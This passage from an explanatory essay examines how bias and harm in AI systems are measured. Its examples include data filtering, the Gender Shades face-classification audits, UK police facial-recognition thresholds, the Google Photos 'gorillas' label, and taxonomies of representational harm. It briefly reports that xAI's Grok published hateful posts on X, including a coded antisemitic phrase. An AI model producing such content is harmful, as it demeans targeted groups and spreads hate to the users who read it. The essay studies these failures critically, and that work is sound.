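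After this treatment, models trained with some 4chan text were less toxic than models trained on C4 alone, and they kept more of their general ability. About 10% 4chan text gave the best result, and adding more made the results worse. Developers who release a model without this treatment would do better with clean data. The models were far smaller than Grok or Gemini, so 10% may not be the right figure for those.

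Both studies concern toxic language, but the Google warnings contained none. A toxicity filter would keep a sentence like "Call the emergency services if you feel unsafe." A model can learn from crime reports and other ordinary articles to associate Algerians with danger, much as word embeddings learned from the news to associate nurses with women. Deleting hateful pages would remove only some of the text from which a model learns that association.

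Filtering the training data would have had a better chance with Grok, whose posts were openly hateful. But a filter that wasn't built to detect coded phrases would miss "every damn time", because its three words are harmless on their own. Grok also took in new posts from X as it wrote its replies, so it would have been exposed to hate speech however clean its training data was. If instructed to match the tone of a thread, a model that had never learned what the phrase means might even be more likely to repeat it. Better instructions and a check on each reply before publication seem more direct protections. xAI announced such a check on 8 July, after the posts had appeared.

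### Counting the answers and the people who saw them

Testers can count how often a prompt produces a hateful answer or a warning, but they need to repeat it many times. Suppose Google showed the warning at random in 30% of answers, whatever the group. Someone who searched once for an Italian and once for an Algerian would have a 21% chance (0.3 × 0.7) of getting a warning only for the Algerian, and the same chance of getting one only for the Italian. If a thousand users did this, about 210 would have screenshots that seemed to prove prejudice against Algerians, and about 210 would have screenshots that seemed to prove prejudice against Italians. People post the striking ones. With 100 searches for each group, a real difference between 30% and 60% would be hard to miss.

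Giskard (2026), an AI safety company, made a more thorough count. Its study, StereoTales, tested 23 models in ten languages, including models from Google, Anthropic and OpenAI, according to LeMagIT's *Tous les grands modèles d’IA véhiculent des stéréotypes « préjudiciables » (étude)* (2026). The models wrote stories, and three language models extracted the characters' traits. Statistical tests found 1,580 associations between a trait and a group that appeared more often than chance would explain, such as a lack of education in characters with low incomes. Giskard asked 247 people to rate how harmful these associations were from 1 to 5, with about seven ratings for each, and classed the 118 that scored at least 4 as harmful.

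That is about 7% of the associations, not of stories or users. The ratings record what people think of a stereotype shown to them, but don't measure how it affects someone who comes across it in a story. Giskard has a commercial interest in finding such faults, although a threshold of 4 out of 5 is fairly strict.

It is harder to establish from outside how many people saw the answers. X displays a view count under each post, so outsiders could gauge part of Grok's audience until xAI deleted the posts, but the count doesn't show how many different people saw them or how many saw screenshots elsewhere. Google publishes no such count for an AI Overview. Users can't switch the feature off, and in a Common Sense Media survey cited in PBS's *Google's AI search features pose unacceptable risk to children, new report finds*, three-quarters of American children aged 9 to 17 used AI summaries in search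 results. These facts suggest how many people such a fault could reach, but not how many typed "I'm alone with a" and a nationality before the story broke. Perhaps very few did, and most people learned of the answers from the coverage.

Google could count those searches from its logs, but the logs would not record how the answers affected people. An Algerian who read one may have felt humiliated, and a nervous user may have left a room or called the police about somebody harmless. A woman in real danger may have found the number she needed. If Google removed every warning to make the answers equal, it would prevent the humiliation and the false alarms, but a woman in danger would no longer get the number. The simplest way to treat people equally is to ask every user what is wrong and give the emergency number to anyone who may be in danger, whoever they are with.

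## Photo recognition: error rates and the harms they leave out

In 2018 Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru showed in *Gender Shades* that commercial programs got the gender of darker-skinned women in photographs wrong up to 34.7% of the time, compared with at most 0.8% for lighter-skinned men. Measuring error rates exposed this problem and helped to reduce it, but it would almost certainly have missed a very different failure in 2015, when Google Photos labelled two Black people as gorillas.

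### Gender Shades

Buolamwini and Gebru tested programs from Microsoft, IBM and the Chinese company Face++ that classify faces as "male" or "female". The usual test collections contained too few darker-skinned women to measure how well such programs worked on them. Darker-skinned women made up 4.4% of the people in IJB-A, a collection from a US government agency. So Buolamwini and Gebru assembled portraits of 1,270 members of parliament from three African and three European countries, and sorted them by skin type on a scale that dermatologists use.

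IBM's program misclassified 34.7% of the darker-skinned women, 12.0% of the darker-skinned men, 7.1% of the lighter-skinned women and 0.3% of the lighter-skinned men. Its overall error rate was 12.1%. With the same errors in each group, its overall rate on a collection with IJB-A's make-up would be

0.044 × 34.7% + 0.160 × 12.0% + 0.202 × 7.1% + 0.594 × 0.3% ≈ 5.1%.

A buyer who saw only this figure would think the program made errors less than half as often, and would learn nothing about the women for whom it made errors most often.

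The most likely cause is that the companies' training photographs were as unbalanced as the test collections, though the companies had not published them. Differences between countries' cameras probably don't explain the gap, because it also appeared among the South African portraits alone. Skin colour by itself doesn't seem to be the cause either. When Muthukumar, Pedapati and colleagues, several of them at IBM, altered the skin colour in photographs for *Understanding Unequal Gender Classification Accuracy from Face Images* (2018), the answers hardly changed. Their evidence pointed to the shape of the lips, eyes and cheeks, and to make-up as a sign of a female face. A program that learned to recognise women mainly from photographs of lighter-skinned women could easily make such mistakes.

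Inioluwa Deborah Raji and Buolamwini repeated the test in August 2018 for *Actionable Auditing* (2019), and added two companies that *Gender Shades* had not covered. These are the error rates for darker-skinned women:

| | *Gender Shades* | August 2018 |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 20.8% | 1.5% |
| Face++ | 34.5% | 4.1% |
| IBM | 34.7% | 17.0% |
| Amazon | – | 31.4% |
| Kairos | – | 22.5% |

The companies criticized publicly had improved, while the two that had not been were still doing badly, so the publicity probably helped. The companies also knew by then what kind of portrait the testers would use, and a low error rate on official portraits doesn't guarantee a low one on badly lit snapshots. IBM stopped selling general-purpose face recognition in 2020, and Microsoft announced in 2022 that it would withdraw its feature that guessed gender.

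### British police searches

Identifying someone requires a different program from guessing their gender, and its mistakes can have worse consequences. British police compare pictures of unknown suspects with about 19 million photographs taken at police stations, and run around 25,000 such searches a month, according to the Home Office's *Summary* (2025) of a test it commissioned.

The full results are in the National Physical Laboratory's *Facial Recognition Technologies* (2025). The laboratory used pictures of 401 volunteers and a database of about 180,000 police photographs, with equal numbers of Asian, Black and white men and women. When the database contained the right person, the program ranked that person first in 3,510 of 3,513 searches. The laboratory then ran searches for people who were not in the database, so that any match was false. The result depended on the threshold, which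 is how similar two faces must be before the program reports a match:

| Threshold | Right person found | False match, all searches | False match, Black women | False match, white women |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 91.9% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| 0.85 | 97.4% | 0.2% | 1.2% | 0.0% |
| 0.80 | 99.0% | 2.7% | 9.9% | 0.1% |
| 0.75 | 99.5% | 13.1% | 38.5% | 3.2% |
| 0.70 | 99.8% | 32.6% | 71.6% | 14.9% |

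At a threshold of 0.80, searches for Black women produced false matches almost 100 times as often as searches for white women. At 0.70 they did so only about five times as often, but the gap grew from 10 percentage points to 57. People can therefore disagree about whether lowering the threshold makes the program more biased, depending on whether they use the ratio or the difference. The ratio at 0.80 is imprecise because the margin of error for white women is as large as their rate, but there is no doubt that the gap is large.

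A false match harms a stranger in the database, who may become a suspect and is usually of the same race and sex as the unknown person in the police's picture. The laboratory estimated who these strangers would be if police searched for each group in proportion to its share of arrests. Black women account for about 1% of the arrests it used, but at a threshold of 0.70 they would be 9% of the top false matches. White men account for 69% of the arrests and would be 29% of those false matches. The real database doesn't contain equal numbers of each group, so the actual shares will differ.

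The laboratory also found that the choice of whom to search for can affect the balance more than the program's bias does. Bot Mutiny's *South Wales Police Face Scans Selected Ethnic Minority People at 24%* (2026) summarises Guardian reporting on a different system that officers use to scan faces with a phone. People from ethnic minorities made up 24% of those scanned in 2025, 11% of those arrested and about 7% of the local population. Even if the software never made a mistake, they would still be stopped for scans more often, and error rates don't measure that burden.

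*UK police forces lobbied to use biased facial recognition technology*, by Wilding and Boffey, reports that police chiefs raised the match threshold to reduce false matches, but reversed the decision a month later after forces complained of getting fewer leads. An extract of the story on the website Briefly adds that the higher threshold had cut the share of searches with a possible match from 56% to 14%. Some of the lost leads would have been correct, so the forces had reason to object. But the harm from lowering the threshold again fell mostly on women and on Black and Asian people who had nothing to do with the crime.

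A replacement program will be available to police from 2027. The Home Office's *Stronger laws for police using facial recognition technology* (2026) describes it as "without bias", but the department's summary of the test claims only that the program has accurate settings at which results don't differ significantly between groups. The old program also had such a setting for false matches, 0.85, but police had a reason not to use it. The old program was also out of date. Its maker told Biometric Update that later versions had much less bias (*UK facial recognition bias report reveals Home Office using outdated Cognitec software*).

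Live cameras, which compare passers-by with a list of wanted people, have a better record. In figures for London from POST, the UK Parliament's science and technology office, 2,067 of 2,077 alerts were correct. The ten false alerts were 0.0003% of the faces scanned and about 0.5% of all alerts. The second figure is more useful to an officer who has just received an alert. Performance may vary from place to place. Essex Police paused its live cameras after finding possible problems with accuracy and bias, according to *Why data protection lies at the heart of responsible police use* (2026), a statement by the ICO, Britain's data protection regulator.

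### One label in ten million

In June 2015 Jacky Alciné, a software developer, found that Google Photos had filed pictures of Alciné and a friend, both Black, under "Gorillas". Google apologised and stopped the app from using the label. *Wired* tested the app in 2018 and found that it could find many kinds of animal but no gorillas.

Suppose an app labels ten million pictures and gets 95% of them right. One of its 500,000 mistakes is to call a Black person a gorilla. Correcting that label raises the accuracy from 95% to 95.00001%. Correcting the labels on two chairs that the app called tables raises it by twice as much, so an engineer whose only goal was a higher score would correct the chairs first.

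Scoring each group separately, which worked well in *Gender Shades*, doesn't help here. If one million of the ten million pictures show Black people, a single gorilla label gives an error rate of 0.0001% for them and zero for everyone else. But if the app were equally likely to make this mistake with any picture, a single mistake would fall on a Black person one time in ten. By the usual standards of statistics, the difference could be chance.

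It is also very hard to prove that such a fault has gone. To be 95% confident that it occurs in fewer than one picture in ten million, testers would need *n* pictures without a single case, where

(1 − 1/10,000,000)^*n* = 0.05,

which makes *n* about 30 million. A perfect result on the 597 Chicago portraits that Birhane and colleagues used to test the LAION models would rule out only rates above about 0.5%. Blocking the word was much easier than proving that the app would never misuse it again.

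Labelling a photo of Black people "gorillas" repeats a comparison that racists have used for centuries to treat them as less than human, whereas labelling a chair a table only briefly inconveniences the user. *Taxonomizing and Measuring Representational Harms* (Katzman, Wang and colleagues, 2023) argues that such harm affects the standing of a whole group and not only the people in the picture. The paper points out that neither the word nor the photograph is offensive alone. The harm comes from the combination and its history, so it can't be measured by scoring every wrong word equally.

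### What the score is supposed to measure

Abigail Jacobs and Hanna Wallach set out a way to examine such failures in *Measurement and Fairness* (2021). They took the idea of construct validity, or how well a number matches its concept, from the social sciences, where researchers often infer things they can't observe directly, such as risk, ability or harm. Jacobs and Wallach recommend checks such as whether a measure covers all the important parts of the concept, agrees with other good measures of it, and doesn't vary with unrelated things. They also recommend asking what happens when people start to rely on the measure.

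Overall accuracy is a valid measure of how often an app's labels are right, but as a measure of harm it fails the first check because it treats all mistakes as equally bad. The error rates in *Gender Shades* are better because they show which groups the mistakes affect, but they leave out harm that occurs even when the program makes no measured errors. A program that matched every face to the "male" or "female" in its answer key would score 100%, although some people are neither and nobody can reliably tell a person's gender from a face. Katzman and colleagues treat such apparent perfection as a harm in itself, because it reinforces the belief that gender is visible and has only two forms. On that view, IBM's program was still not a good idea after the improvement, even though it was fairer between groups.

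Katzman and colleagues group measures of bias in image labels into five kinds. An incidence measure checks whether a particular unacceptable output ever occurs, so one gorilla label counts as a failure however large the sample. A distribution measure compares the labels that different groups receive. It can reveal that an app tends to label men by profession and women by appearance, even if every label is correct. A performance measure compares accuracy between groups, as *Gender Shades* did. For the other two kinds, testers change one feature of a picture to see whether the label changes, or examine which parts of the picture the program relied on.

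Incidence measures work best for rare and severe insults, but someone has to think of an insult before anyone can test for it. Katzman and colleagues doubt that anyone could list every offensive combination in advance. A team that knows the history of an insult is more likely to test for it, so the result depends partly on who is on the team.

Katzman and colleagues also distinguish four harms: treating social groups as fixed and natural, stereotyping them, demeaning them and erasing them. Testers can look for each harm with any of the five kinds of measure, but no single measure is definitive. Reducing one harm can increase another. For example, removing the label "menorah" prevents some demeaning mistakes, but it erases Judaism if the app still recognises Christian objects. They suggest that the right balance depends on the users. A social media company might prefer to drop a risky label,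 while developers of a tool that describes pictures to blind people might decide that leaving groups out is worse than sometimes getting them wrong.

### Which mistakes people find harmful

Most studies of bias leave it to researchers to decide which mistakes are stereotypes. In *Measuring machine learning harms from stereotypes*, Wang, Bai and colleagues (2024) asked 80 people in the United States about 80 everyday objects. Only 13 objects were linked with men or women by more than half of the people asked about them. Handbags, for example, were linked with women and trucks with men. Nobody linked 18 of the objects, including keyboards, with either. Zhao and colleagues, in their earlier study of cooking pictures, had counted a program's tendency to detect keyboards in pictures of men as amplified bias. The program's output is skewed, but hardly anyone seems to regard the link between keyboards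 and men as a stereotype.

Wang and colleagues then showed 600 people invented results from searching a phone's photo album for an object. For some, a search for an oven wrongly brought up pictures of women. Others saw mistakes that went against a stereotype or had nothing to do with one. Afterwards, all the participants answered questions about men and women and wrote labels and captions for new pictures. The team found no significant differences between the groups in beliefs, attitudes or behaviour.

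Another 100 people, asked directly about harm, rated mistakes that fitted a stereotype 0.62 points more harmful than neutral ones on a scale from 0 to 9. The difference was 1.06 points among women, and too small among men to distinguish from chance. Women therefore found the mistakes somewhat hurtful, even though a brief exposure had no detectable effect on how people thought or acted. Guilbeault and colleagues, however, found that people's beliefs changed after they searched for pictures of occupations. The two results may differ because a picture of a nurse seems to show who does the job, while a picture of a woman with no oven is an obvious error in a search for ovens.

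In another experiment, with 300 people, women again found mistakes that fitted a stereotype more upsetting than mistakes that broke one, by 0.25 points. Men showed the opposite pattern, by 0.34 points, and were especially upset when the program wrongly detected items such as lipstick on men. Wang and colleagues suggest that this reaction may reflect anxiety about masculinity or hostility to transgender people, in which case developers should give it less weight. They didn't measure the men's motives, so this is partly a guess. But they are right that adding up reported distress can't settle which mistakes to fix, because some people are distressed by things that don't wrong others.

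Corvi, Washington and colleagues (2025), in *Taxonomizing Representational Harms using Speech Act Theory*, avoid relying on such reactions by separating what a system does from what follows. Their approach comes from the philosopher J. L. Austin. In "Can you pass the salt?", Austin would distinguish the words, the request that they make and the effect, which is that someone passes the salt. Corvi and colleagues apply this to text-generating systems and classify stereotyping, demeaning and erasure by the kind of act involved:

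- Stereotyping treats the members of a group as alike and different from others, and makes some trait a mark of truly belonging. Their example is "Gay men are not very masculine."
- Demeaning lowers a group by setting it apart, without making the trait a test of membership, as in "Obviously bisexuals are messed up."
- Erasure makes society seem simpler than it is, as in "There is no way that bisexuality is a real thing."

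In their account, the harm is that the output strengthens an unjust social hierarchy. This happens as soon as the system produces the output, while changes in people's beliefs or feelings may come then or later. Wang's failure to find changed beliefs would therefore not show that a stereotype was harmless. Testers can count the outputs that fit these definitions without waiting years for effects on society. But only someone who already accepts that each such output strengthens a hierarchy can treat the count as a measure of harm, and the count can't show how much each output strengthens it.

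### Four relations between harm and numbers

Anyone with the records can count some harms, such as arrests of innocent people after false matches. Testers can count false matches in the laboratory just as directly, and people who disagree about justice can still agree on the total.

Researchers have to define stereotyping before they can count it. Wang and colleagues counted an object if more than half of the people they asked saw a stereotype, and 13 of 80 objects qualified. The handbag passed easily, with 21 of 23 people, and the oven barely, with 12 of 23. A two-thirds threshold would have excluded the oven, although participants judged its association with women the most harmful of those considered for the next experiment. Researchers can make such a count more reliable by publishing their definition and showing how the total changes with it, but that won't settle the dispute over what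 counts as a stereotype.

Other harms could be counted, but outsiders lack the records. Nobody outside the police can estimate how many innocent people the old search program has put under suspicion, because the Home Office and police chiefs have refused to disclose the threshold. The regulator, the ICO, complained in its *Statement on the National Physical Laboratory facial recognition technology report* (2025) that it had not known of the bias until shortly before publication, despite regular contact with the Home Office.

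The Home Office says that trained staff check every match before anyone acts on it. But in November 2026, police inspectors found that some investigators didn't know that a match was only a lead and not evidence. Bot Mutiny's *UK Police Inspectors Warn Retrospective Facial Recognition Risks Wrongful Arrests* (2026) adds that in a small number of cases officers relied too heavily on matches and took inappropriate action. The campaign group Big Brother Watch says forces don't log their use of the searches, so people may become suspects without learning why. Quinn's *ICO Demands “Urgent Clarity” on Police Facial Recognition Bias* reports that police commissioners said there was no evidence so far of harm to any individual, but attributed this more to luck than to design. That lack of evidence is only slightly reassuring without proper logs.

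Humiliation may have no common unit of measurement. People can rate their humiliation from 0 to 9, but one rating of 9 and nine ratings of 1 give the same total, and few would call the two situations equally bad. Nobody can say how many mislabelled chairs would do as much harm as one photo of a Black person labelled "gorilla". British employment tribunals award money for injury to feelings, but they can settle a claim without showing that the money is worth as much as the lost dignity.

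A developer can ban an output that causes such a harm without first measuring the harm, as Google did. The ban also stops people from using the app to find photos of real gorillas, but most people would probably accept that. Bans are harder to defend when they block a word that a community uses about itself, as the blocklist for the C4 web collection did.

### The dispute over counting

The best argument for measurement is that it turns scattered complaints into a pattern that companies and governments find hard to dismiss. An error rate of 34.7% is harder to explain as bad luck than a single case of a program taking a woman for a man. The British test had a similar effect, and the government now plans to require independent tests for bias by age, gender and race, and to create a watchdog that could ask a court to stop a police force from using the technology. A judge could hardly enforce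 such a rule without an agreed test. The dispute over the threshold also shows why enforcement matters, since the police forces that objected were willing to accept more biased results to get more leads.

Arvind Narayanan, who had helped to measure the stereotypes in word embeddings, made the opposing case in a 2022 lecture at Princeton, *The Limits of the Quantitative Approach to Discrimination*. He argued that quantitative studies of discrimination mainly serve to justify the status quo and, as currently practised, do more harm than good. One reason is that researchers usually start by assuming that there is no discrimination, so the people affected have to prove that there is. In the example of the ten million pictures, researchers who started from that assumption would dismiss the gorilla label as possibly due to chance. Researchers also often depend on companies for data, and a company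 can choose what to release.

Narayanan also objects that most datasets show one decision at one moment, while discrimination builds up over time. Suppose a career has five promotions, and at each one women succeed at 90% of the men's rate. Every promotion passes the four-fifths rule, but women reach the top at 0.9⁵, or 59%, of the men's rate.

This example also suggests a reply to Narayanan's criticism, because a calculation revealed what the single figures didn't show. Researchers can follow people through several decisions, and a law can require a company to prove that its product is safe instead of making the public prove that it isn't. These remedies would answer much of the criticism, but they require access and legal power that researchers seldom have. Until researchers have both, a finding of "no significant bias" from data that a company has selected deserves much less trust than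 a finding of bias from the same data.

Lily Hu and Issa Kohler-Hausmann's *What's Sex Got to Do with Fair Machine Learning?* (2020) raises a deeper objection to paired tests, which treat sex or race as something a tester can change while leaving everything else the same. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann argue that social facts such as a person's job, clothes and treatment by others are part of what it means to be a woman or a man in a given society, rather than effects of sex as a separate trait. If a tester holds all these facts constant, little is left to vary, and the test may miss much of what people mean by sex discrimination.

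When the experiment changed only skin colour, the program's answers hardly changed, so a tester who equated race with skin colour would have found almost no racial bias. Yet the commercial programs failed far more often on real women with darker skin.

Defenders of paired tests can reply that the tests don't need a theory of what race is. Gao and colleagues measured how a model responded when they changed the name on a résumé, and an employer has no good reason to respond to the name. That is useful evidence, provided nobody presents it as the whole effect of race. The objection is stronger when a paired test finds no difference, because it would have found none at the invented bank despite the bank's 60-point gap.
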